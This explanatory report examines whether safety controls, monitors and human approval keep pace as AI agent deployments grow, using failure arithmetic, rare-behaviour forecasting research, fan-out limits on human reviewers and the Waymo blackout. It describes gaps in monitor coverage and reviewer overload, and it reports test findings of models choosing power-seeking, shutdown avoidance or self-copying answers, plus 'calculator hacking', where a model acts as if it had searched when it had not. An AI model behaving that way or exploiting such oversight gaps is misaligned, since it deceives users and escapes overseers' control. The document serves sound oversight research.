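# Whether safety controls keep pace as AI agent deployments multiply

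## Agents, customers and actions: what is growing

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, using other software to look things up and change things. Organisations already use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents. People and other systems are assigned to stop each agent from doing harm, or to notice when it has. For example, a manager approves large payments, a second program scans outgoing messages for private data, and an engineer reads new code before it goes live. A company can copy an agent in minutes but can't copy the manager or the engineer, so the checks may fall behind the agents' work.

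This section is about growth in the use of AI agents, which can strain safety checks even when the underlying model stays the same. In AI governance, "responsible scaling" usually refers instead to company policies that tie stricter safeguards to a model's capabilities.

### One refund, step by step

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a repeating loop of planning, acting and observing. A language model on its own only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into commands to other software (the agent's tools) and feeds the results back to the model as text.

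An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The model produces a plan to find the order, and the harness queries the order database, which returns a price of £40 and a delivery date six days ago. The model then requests the shop's refund policy, which allows refunds for damage within thirty days, and issues a command to the payment system to refund £40. Once the confirmation arrives, it marks the order as refunded and emails the customer. Each result feeds into the next plan, so if the database had returned no matching order, the agent would probably have sent the customer a question instead.

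That refund took five tool calls: two lookups, a payment, a change to a record and an email. Each call is an *action*. The lookups only read data, while the other three calls change something outside the agent, and the shop would struggle to take back the email. The instructions, permissions and data together make up a *deployment*. If another firm gave the same model different instructions and tools to sort job applications, that would be a separate deployment.

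A *control* is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harmful actions. The shop might cap what the payment tool accepts at £100, require staff to confirm anything larger, and run a monitor that raises an alarm when one address receives many refunds. Reid and colleagues separate prevention controls, which work before a failure, from recovery controls, which catch a failure under way and limit the damage. Both kinds depend on things like agent identities and logs, and both need periodic testing.

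*Oversight* is people's ability to see what agents do, understand it and intervene in time. Unlike the £100 cap, it doesn't work when nobody is on duty. Reid and colleagues write that oversight of even a single agent requires a reviewer who can keep up with the pace and volume of its decisions and make sense of them.

### From developer to customer

The refund involves four parties. A *developer* trained the model, and a *platform* hosts and sells the agent service. The shop is the *deployer*, which put the agent to work, and the customer with the kettle is the person affected. A platform usually serves many customer organisations, called *tenants*, from shared systems. One company can have several of these roles. Anthropic trains the Claude models and also sells a coding agent, Claude Code, while Microsoft sells a platform and runs its own agents on it.

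The developer influences more deployments than anyone else but sees the least of what happens in each. Training affects every deployment of a model at once; Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that the company cannot reliably link a business customer's separate requests into one session. It also cannot tell whether a financial trade that Claude orders goes through, or whether a person later checks the result. In the refund case, the developer might see a command to pay £40 but could not know whether the kettle was cracked.

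A platform can give each agent an identity, restrict the tools it can use, record its actions and set the defaults for every tenant. A billing change at Microsoft illustrates how widely a default can apply. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reported that from 1 December Microsoft would turn on usage-based billing by default for its small-business Copilot licences, with a preset limit of 4,000 credits per user per month. The resellers who manage those accounts can adjust the limit or set it to zero. A platform can set a default permission or logging rule in the same way.

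Only the deployer knows the task. It writes the instructions, grants the permissions, decides who approves what, and can choose not to use an agent at all. It may also have the least technical knowledge of the four parties, because organisations can now buy agents without any in-house expertise, as Reid and colleagues observe. The affected customer has the weakest position. They can complain, dispute a charge or ask for a human only after the agent has acted, and they may not know that an agent was involved.

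### Three kinds of growth

Suppose the shop belongs to a retail group with ten brands. Each brand has its own refund agent, each agent handles 100 requests a day, and each request takes five actions. From the platform's side that makes one tenant, ten agents and 5,000 actions a day. Any of these numbers can rise while the other two stay put:

| What happens | Tenants | Agents | Actions a day | What comes under strain |
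| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary day | 1 | 10 | 5,000 | |
| Requests triple after Christmas | 1 | 10 | 15,000 | Approval, review and monitoring |
| Each brand splits its agent into four, one per language | 1 | 40 | 5,000 | Inventory and ownership |
| The group sells two brands, which keep their agents | 3 | 10 | 5,000 | Separation and consistent settings |

Each additional agent has to be tracked and given an owner. The software company SAP calls it "agent sprawl" when a business creates agents faster than it can list them, assign owners, control their permissions and retire those it no longer needs. Even an idle agent adds to this problem. A forgotten refund agent, for example, keeps its access to the payment system, and nobody is responsible for responding if it misbehaves.

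Microsoft runs hundreds of thousands of agents internally, too many for anyone to review by hand, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026). Its administrators use a central registry, Agent 365, to find agents that are unused, duplicated or without an owner. They decide which to look at first based on each agent's permissions, connections to other systems and usage. Garima Tiwari, a product manager on the project, said the hardest part was building a weekly routine in which the security, IT and business teams worked from the same facts.

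Extra tenants create a different kind of work, mostly for the platform. Once the group has sold two brands, their order records must stay out of reach of the agents that used to work alongside them. The settings also begin to diverge, because three companies now make their own changes where one did before. If the platform finds a flaw in the refund cap, it has to get the fix to all three companies, including any that changed the cap. No single retailer can inspect all ten agents any more. Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem when agents from several organisations work in a shared environment, where each organisation governs its own agents and has to rely on agreed rules for the rest.

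The number of actions most directly affects the people and programs that do the checking. If 5% of refunds exceed the cap, staff confirm 50 a day in ordinary times and 150 a day after Christmas. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, describe the costs of monitoring using the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients. If the bank logs every step, storage and processing become impractical, and other companies still hold part of the record. Checking in real time takes computing power. They cite classifiers from Anthropic that added more than 20% to the cost of running a model, until the company cut the extra to about 1% by giving all traffic a light check and saving the expensive one for whatever looked risky. Even with that saving, someone who knows banking still has to review each flagged case and decide whether the agent's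 judgement was defensible.

### How many, and how fast

Microsoft publishes figures on agents, customers and actions. It released Agent 365 to customers in May 2026, and by July the registry held nearly 40 million agents across tens of thousands of companies, according to CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*. That was more than the number of paid Copilot seats at the time, about 30 million. In October the agent count passed 50 million, up 30% in a quarter, as Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom* reported. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October earnings call, reports that more than 120,000 customers were using Foundry, Microsoft's service for building agents and other AI software. It also reports that Microsoft's auditing product had covered 7.6 billion agent activities, five times as many as a quarter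 earlier.

Those figures put the rise in audited activity per registered agent at almost fourfold in three months, which is probably too high. The auditing figure rises whenever customers switch on auditing for more of their agents, even if the agents do no more work. The registry product was only months old, so some of the growth in its figure must be companies listing agents they already had. Two other measures avoid most of these problems. Code changes proposed by agents on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, rose sixfold in six months according to AlphaSense, and Millward reported that automated tasks in Copilot had nearly doubled since July. Growth of 30% a quarter compounds to about 70% in six months, so work on Microsoft's systems seems to be growing a good deal faster than the number of agents.

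Usage data from Salesforce, which sells an agent platform called Agentforce, look similar. Assodigitale's *Agenti AI raddoppiati nelle aziende nell’ultimo anno, in alcuni settori triplicati* (2026) reports that the average number of agents per company doubled in a year. Salesforce also reports that the number of distinct tasks agents complete was growing at a compound 15% a month in April 2026, which would multiply it more than fivefold if it continued for a year. The first figure describes companies that had settled into using the product, while the second may include new customers. The retail numbers are close to the Christmas row in the table above. The average retail agent performs one or two actions for most of the year, and its workload jumps in the peak season.

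The kind of action is changing too. The share of "action" tools rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026, according to a widely repeated figure from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Stein collected 177,436 publicly available tools built on the Model Context Protocol, the most common open standard for connecting agents to other software, and used a language model to sort them into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something. Only tools that change something count as "action" tools, so the word is narrower here than in the refund example, where a lookup was also an action.

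The rise from 27% to 65% was in the share of downloads. Stein had download data for 3,854 of the 19,388 software packages and counted each installation as one use of every tool in the package. The data leave out private tools and the ready-made connectors in chatbots, and Stein warns that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Srikumar and Nguyen, among others, present the figure as a share of the tools that agents use, which can't be established from download data. (A chart caption in *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's own summary, gives the starting point as 24%.) The upward trend is still hard to doubt, since the share among tools from registered companies went from 21% to 71%, and total downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

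General-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer, drove most of the shift. This matters for controls because a £100 cap is easy to put on a refund tool but has no obvious place on a tool that can click through any website. The supply of tools is also less limited by human effort than it was. Stein found signs of AI help in 6% of new packages in January 2025 and in 62% thirteen months later.

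The best evidence on what agents do with their tools is a sample of 998,481 tool calls that Anthropic drew from its business customers' traffic in late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half were in software engineering. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls. This low share is consistent with Stein's 65%, since most changes agents make, such as file edits, can be undone. However, Claude assigned these labels from a partial view of each deployment. People appeared to be involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

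*The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%.

The most quoted forecast is from the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026), which predicts that the average global Fortune 500 company will have more than 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Gartner's announcement gives no method, and a ten-thousandfold rise in three years must depend heavily on what counts as an agent. Microsoft's July figures work out to an average of between 400 and 4,000 registered agents per company, although the largest companies will be well above that. Microsoft itself already has more than 150,000 agents, but it makes the software and has more reason than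 most companies to use it widely.

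## What "keeping pace" means, and the arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a company's agents cause one or two failures a day that no control stops, and the company then runs ten times as many agents. Whether its controls keep pace depends on which quantity should stay the same. An engineer might look at the *failure rate*, or unstopped failures per million actions. The staff who clean up after failures care about the *failure count*, or unstopped failures per day. An executive or a regulator might look at the *ratio of harm to benefit* and accept more failures if the agents do proportionally more good.

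If the controls work as well as before, the incident rate stays constant while the number of incidents rises tenfold, from one or two a day to fifteen. The company could still truthfully report an unchanged safety record for that year.

### The aviation argument of the 1990s

Aviation officials faced this problem thirty years ago. According to the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997), US commercial aviation had 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures. The accident rate had fallen sharply between 1950 and 1970, then stayed flat for two decades. Traffic kept growing, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expected more than 800 million passengers in 2007, three times the number in 1980. At a flat accident rate, more traffic means more crashes. The commission cited a Boeing projection that, unless the global rate fell,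 an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015.

The commission proposed a national goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by a factor of five within ten years. Even if traffic had tripled, meeting that goal would have left 40% fewer fatal accidents. The commission also thought it unrealistic for the FAA to rely on hands-on inspection in such a fast-growing industry, and wanted airlines to do more to monitor themselves.

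The weekly crashes that Boeing projected did not happen. Boeing data published by the Flight Safety Foundation show 65 fatal accidents worldwide in the ten years to 2015, or one every eight weeks. There were also 159 hull losses (roughly, aircraft damaged beyond repair), or about one every three weeks. Boeing's projection may have used a broader definition of a crash, but neither figure is close to weekly. The worldwide rate for that decade was 0.29 fatal accidents per million departures, about the rate the United States had reached by 1997.

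An agent's action is not a stable unit in the way that a departure fairly is. The refund agent in the previous section took five actions per refund. If a new version took ten and made the same number of mistakes, its failure rate per action would halve, but customers would be no better off. Counting failures per completed task avoids this problem. Comparing harm with benefit does too, but benefit is hard to measure and often goes to different people from those harmed. A retailer gains from faster refunds, while its customers suffer most of the harm if an agent leaks their addresses.

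The right standard probably depends on the harm. Shops already treat wrong refunds as a cost of doing business, so a constant failure rate seems reasonable there. The number of failures matters more when the harm is irreversible, or when a fixed number of people have to deal with each incident.

### How many failures get through

A rough estimate of the failure count needs only four numbers:

failures per day = actions per day × harmful share × (1 − coverage × catch rate)

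The *harmful share* is the fraction of attempted actions that would do harm if nothing stopped them. *Coverage* is the share of actions that a control examines. The *catch rate* is the share of examined harmful actions that the control stops, or one minus its *miss rate*. Coverage multiplied by the catch rate is the share of all harmful actions that the control stops.

If a company has 1,000 agents that each attempt 500 actions a day, they attempt 500,000 actions in total. If one in 50,000 is harmful, that is ten harmful actions a day. A control that covers 95% of actions and catches 89% of the harmful ones it covers stops about 85% of all harmful actions, so about 1.5 a day get through. The next section gives the source of the 89%; the other inputs are hypothetical. The table shows what happens at ten times the volume.

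| Situation | Harmful actions attempted per day | Failures per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Today: 95% coverage, 89% catch rate | 10 | 1.5 |
| Ten times the volume, same control | 100 | 15 |
| Ten times the volume, full coverage, 89% catch rate | 100 | 11 |
| Ten times the volume, 95% coverage, perfect catch rate | 100 | 5 |
| Ten times the volume, full coverage, 98.5% catch rate | 100 | 1.5 |
| Ten times the volume, same control, harmful share cut to 1 in 500,000 | 10 | 1.5 |

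With the same control, the failure rate stays at about three per million actions when volume grows tenfold, so the control meets the constant-rate standard but not the constant-count one. To keep the count at 1.5 a day at that volume, the company can let through only about 1.5% of harmful actions. Improving the checker can't achieve this while 5% of actions go unexamined, because those alone account for five failures a day. A better checker is enough only until volume has roughly tripled. Beyond that, the company has to examine a larger share of actions or make harmful ones rarer, for example with a better model or narrower permissions.

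The formula is accurate only if harmful actions are equally common among the actions that the control examines and those it doesn't, which is often doubtful. If the unexamined 5% consists of agents' clicks in a web browser, which a monitor has trouble following, it could easily contain half of the harmful actions. In the original example, five of the ten harmful actions would then go unexamined, and the checker would miss about 0.6 of the other five. In total, 5.6 harmful actions a day would get through instead of 1.5.

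Failures also differ in how much damage they do and how long they last. A simple way to include both is to multiply the failure count by

immediate damage + (damage per day × days until someone notices)

If each failure costs £200 at once and another £100 a day until somebody finds it, and finding it takes five days, each failure costs £700 and 1.5 a day cost about £1,100. At ten times the volume with the same control, the cost would be £11,000 a day if detection still took five days. But if the same few people investigate ten times as many incidents, a backlog will build up. If detection then takes twenty days, each failure costs £2,200 and the daily total is about £34,000, roughly thirty times the original figure. The ratio of harm to benefit can therefore worsen even if the failure rate stays constant.

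Using an average cost also hides how much failures differ in severity. A control that catches 89% of harmful actions may miss mostly £10 errors, or it may miss the deletion of a customer database, and the catch rate alone doesn't show which.

The average of 1.5 failures a day holds whether or not failures are independent, but any estimate of how often good and bad days occur relies on independence. If failures are independent, the company will have none on about one day in five and more than five on about one day in 200. The same average is also compatible with a year of no failures followed by 560 in an afternoon, which is the kind of pattern to expect when many agents share a flaw. Anyone who plans staffing around 1.5 incidents a day is implicitly assuming independence.

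### Why a clean test is weak evidence

The share of actions that are harmful is the hardest of these numbers to measure. If one action in 50,000 is harmful, a test of 1,000 actions will contain no harmful ones 98% of the time.

Drug researchers have the same difficulty with rare side effects, which they handle with the *rule of three*. If n trials produce no events, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the event's rate is about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of n trials with no events is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so any rate above 3/n would produce at least one event in more than 95% of such tests. Medical writers first discussed the rule in 1975, and drug regulators require it, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

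By this rule, 1,000 clean actions are compatible with a harmful share of up to 3 in 1,000. For the company with 500,000 actions a day, that would mean as many as 1,500 harmful attempts daily. Showing that the share is below 1 in 50,000, or ten attempts a day, takes 150,000 clean actions. If volume grows tenfold, the test has to grow in proportion to keep the same daily limit, because showing a share below 1 in 500,000 takes 1.5 million clean actions.

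The rule also assumes that testers recognise every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If a grader recognises only half of harmful actions, the limit doubles to 6/n.

Even large tests by AI developers can miss rare failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A type of failure that never appeared in the simulation could still occur as often as once in 18,000 tasks, and the true upper limit is probably higher because tasks from one company's staff resemble each other. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

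### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

The rule of three uses only the fact that a test produced no failures. A clean test also contains information about how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used this information to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test.

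Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Jones and colleagues define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour in question. If a query gets a harmful answer three times in 10,000 attempts, its elicitation probability is about 0.03%, and a tester who tried it once would almost certainly mark it as safe.

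They then define several measures of risk for a deployment that receives n queries. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The *aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one response shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

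The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when the riskiest query is very unlikely to produce one. With 10,000 queries that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

All of these depend heavily on the few most dangerous queries, which a small test probably won't include. To estimate how dangerous they are, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. Higher scores mean higher probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, implies that for a broad class of distributions the logarithm of S is close to a straight line at high scores:

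log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. This is called the *Gumbel-tail* method, after the distribution that the maximum approaches in such cases.

Now let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds, which serves as the forecast for the worst of n queries. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, and the logarithm of 1/n is −log n. Substituting into the line gives

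−log n = a·Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The published equation has log n − b in the bracket, which doesn't follow from the previous line and appears to be a slip. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the same formula with a plus sign.

To turn the forecast back into a probability, one computes p = exp(−exp(−Q)). As an illustration, take a = −5 and b = −20. For 900 queries, Q is −2.64, and the worst query has about a 1 in 1.2 million chance of producing the behaviour. For 90,000 queries, Q is −1.72 and the chance is about 1 in 260. A hundredfold increase in use has made the worst query several thousand times more dangerous, with no change to the model. (With the published sign, the same line would give a probability above 99% at only 900 queries.)

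In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They split the queries into small test sets and much larger simulated deployments, and compared the forecast for the worst query with the actual worst one. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, from 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% were.

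A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by much more. The average error over the whole range was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Since 72% of forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so some of these errors would make little practical difference. The Gumbel-tail method still did better than a simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

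The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate gives a developer false confidence. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve forecasts. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method leans towards caution.

Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. When no test query elicited the keyword more than half the time but some deployment query did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

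Another of their experiments is closer to a platform with many customers. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a deployer writes for a model, covering fields such as sales, medicine and education. Under each prompt, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast for the worst system prompt was off by 0.05 on average, on a probability scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. Each new deployment is in effect another draw from this pool of instructions, so in principle a platform could forecast how bad the worst of its next 90,000 deployments will be. However, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, answering multiple-choice questions is quite different from acting with real tools.

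### When use differs from the test

All of these forecasts assume that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues guaranteed this by splitting a single pool at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports another success for forecasts based on extreme value theory, using 30% of 7,725 harmful queries as the test and the other 70% as the deployment. But the queries were made up of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals, so nearly every question in the deployment had also appeared in the test in different words.

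Schwarzer and Niekum explain how the forecast can otherwise be far too low. Suppose one query in 300 is of an unusual and dangerous kind. A test of 44 queries will probably contain none, while a deployment of 900 will contain about three. The line then describes only the ordinary queries. This can happen even when both sets come from the same distribution, because the test is small.

They found this on real data as well. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although the deployment was only about eight times the size of the test.

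Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and changed the model very little, but they have tried it only on models much smaller than the leading ones.

The assumption that new requests resemble old ones is more plausible for some kinds of agent growth than for others. It probably holds when a retailer's existing agents handle three times as many refunds after Christmas, but not when a platform signs up its first hospital. Attackers also adapt their queries to what works, which Jones and colleagues did not model.

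### Forecasts checked against real use

The largest simulated deployments in Jones and colleagues' study had 500,000 queries, far fewer than a popular model receives in a day. OpenAI has since compared a different kind of forecast with what happened after release. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed its last response and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counted how often the replacements showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad responses in the simulation is used directly as the forecast, without extrapolation.

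According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers made forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its production data and reconstructed what the method would have forecast for earlier releases. Over 60 comparisons, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

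Many of the rates changed little from one model to the next, which makes this result less impressive than it sounds. For GPT-5.4, nine of the 20 rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, and assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation was more useful for behaviours whose rates changed more. Across releases, when a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

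The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live system, and estimate that with a perfect simulation the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

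Williams and colleagues also found that misbehaviour rates drifted while a model was in use. The rate of the typical behaviour varied more during one model's deployment than it changed when a new model replaced it. OpenAI was adjusting its instructions to the models at the time, which may explain part of the drift. Still, the harmful share in the formula above evidently changes over time, so a company cannot measure it once and multiply it by next year's volume.

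Most of this evidence comes from chat and excludes business and coding traffic. Agents are harder to simulate because a replayed agent must not send real emails or delete real files. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the second model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a record of past tool responses and other aids, another model could no longer distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 gave misbehaviour rates similar to the real ones. This is encouraging, but forecasting a new model's behaviour is harder.

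OpenAI says the simulation can measure behaviours as rare as about one in 200,000 messages. If an agent's action is comparable to a message, the simulation can measure a harmful share of 1 in 50,000 actions. If volume grows tenfold and the control stays the same, keeping the number of failures steady would require a harmful share of 1 in 500,000, which is too rare for the simulation to measure.

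## Asking a person to approve each action

A company that can't make harmful actions rare enough has to stop more of them, and the standard way is to ask a person first. *Approval* is a person's yes or no before an agent acts. The harness pauses, shows the proposed command or payment, and continues only if the person agrees. When people review every action, coverage is 100%, so the number of failures depends only on how often they reject the harmful ones.

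Asking a person to approve each action works if they have time to look at each request, understand what the action will do, and still pay attention after a long run of harmless requests. All of this gets harder as volume grows. At ten seconds per action, the company in the previous section, whose agents attempt 500,000 actions a day, would need nearly 1,400 hours of human work a day, or about 174 people working eight-hour days. If the number of actions rose tenfold, it would need about 1,740 people.

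Ten seconds is also too short to understand many actions, because the effect of a command depends on the steps before it. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, give the example of Magentic-One, a system of five agents. When researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart, the agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling more than 7,000 words, to answer. Anyone who had to approve the sixtieth step would have had to read much of that exchange to understand it.

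### How many agents one person can run

Robotics researchers worked on the problem of time more than twenty years ago. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called *fan-out*, the number of robots that one person can operate at once. It depends on two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long the person then spends on getting it going again. One robot takes up a share of the person's time equal to interaction time divided by the sum of the two, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

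fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If an agent works alone for 30 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, it takes up 3 of every 33 minutes, so one person could run 11 such agents.

One person could approve actions for at most eleven agents, and only by answering requests every minute of the day, with each request arriving just as the previous one ended. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying below that level would limit the person to seven agents.

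Interaction time also tends to rise with the number of robots. In *Fan-out*, a 2004 follow-up, Olsen and Wood broke it down into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two steps take longer when there are more robots. If interaction time rose from 3 minutes to 5, fan-out would fall from 11 to 7.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), which Goodrich co-wrote, found that the two most common versions of the formula overestimate how many robots people manage, partly because people misjudge how long they can leave a robot alone. The larger their error, the further they fall short of the ceiling.

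Queues further reduce the number of agents one person can oversee. Suppose one person looks after 11 agents, and the 30 minutes and the 3 minutes are averages, with the actual times varying at random. In a standard queueing model with exponentially distributed times, an agent waits an average of 6.4 minutes before the person gets to its request, and only about eight of the 11 agents are working at any moment. If all 11 ask at the same moment, the average wait is 15 minutes and the last agent waits half an hour.

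Cummings and Mitchell put waiting into the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With a 3-minute wait, the 11 agents become six. With a 12-minute wait they become three.

Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones, with varying levels of software help. Under a heavy workload, accounting for the measured time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted number of drones one person could handle by between 36% and 67%. Between 63% and 72% of the waiting arose because the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention, rather than from queues.

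An approval request shows the person that an agent is waiting, so this loss should be smaller for approvals. It would matter if agents were allowed to go ahead unless someone objected, which is the obvious way to ease the load. In one version of the experiment, the software armed and fired by itself unless the operator stopped it within 30 seconds, and this was the version that still lost 36%. Only three people tried each version, so the percentages are rough.

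### A power cut in San Francisco

Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many confirmation requests came at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested.

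Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a later filing to California's utilities regulator. Some lights were out by noon, and for several hours the cars coped. At about 5 pm requests rose well above their usual level, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The regulator reserves this category for cars that can't proceed without outside help. Waymo says ordinary traffic caused some of these stops, and that in over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself.

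*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo said at a March hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed the hotline.

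Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that two months after the power cut, about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one worker for every 43 cars. Whether that is too many cars per worker depends on how often the cars send requests for help. Waymo won't disclose this, and neither would the six other companies that US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

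The fan-out formula at least shows how quickly one person can become unable to keep up when cars request confirmation more often. If each confirmation takes 30 seconds, one person can serve 43 cars as long as each car requests confirmation no more than once every 21 minutes or so. If each car requests it every five minutes, the same person can serve ten.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's explanation is consistent with this. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment, and after the power cut it said it was refining them "to match our current scale". The main fix is that Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to ask for confirmation less often.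 It also added a staff alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights.

Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone study, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to control how robotaxi companies use remote assistance. SFMTA wants the companies' emergency-planning duties to grow with their fleets.

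Waymo's remote workers give advice that the car can reject, which isn't strictly approval, but requests for their help queue up in the same way as approval requests. As with incidents, staffing for an average day fails when one cause affects many agents at once. If a payment provider changed its error messages, every refund agent in the retail group might ask for help within the same few minutes. A refund can usually wait, but a car in the path of an ambulance needs an answer immediately, as does an agent that has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database.

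A person can also answer quickly but wrongly. Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus displaying its stop sign after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information.

### What people let through

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest test of whether people answer permission prompts correctly. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They used Claude Code in a specially built environment, knowing they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran.

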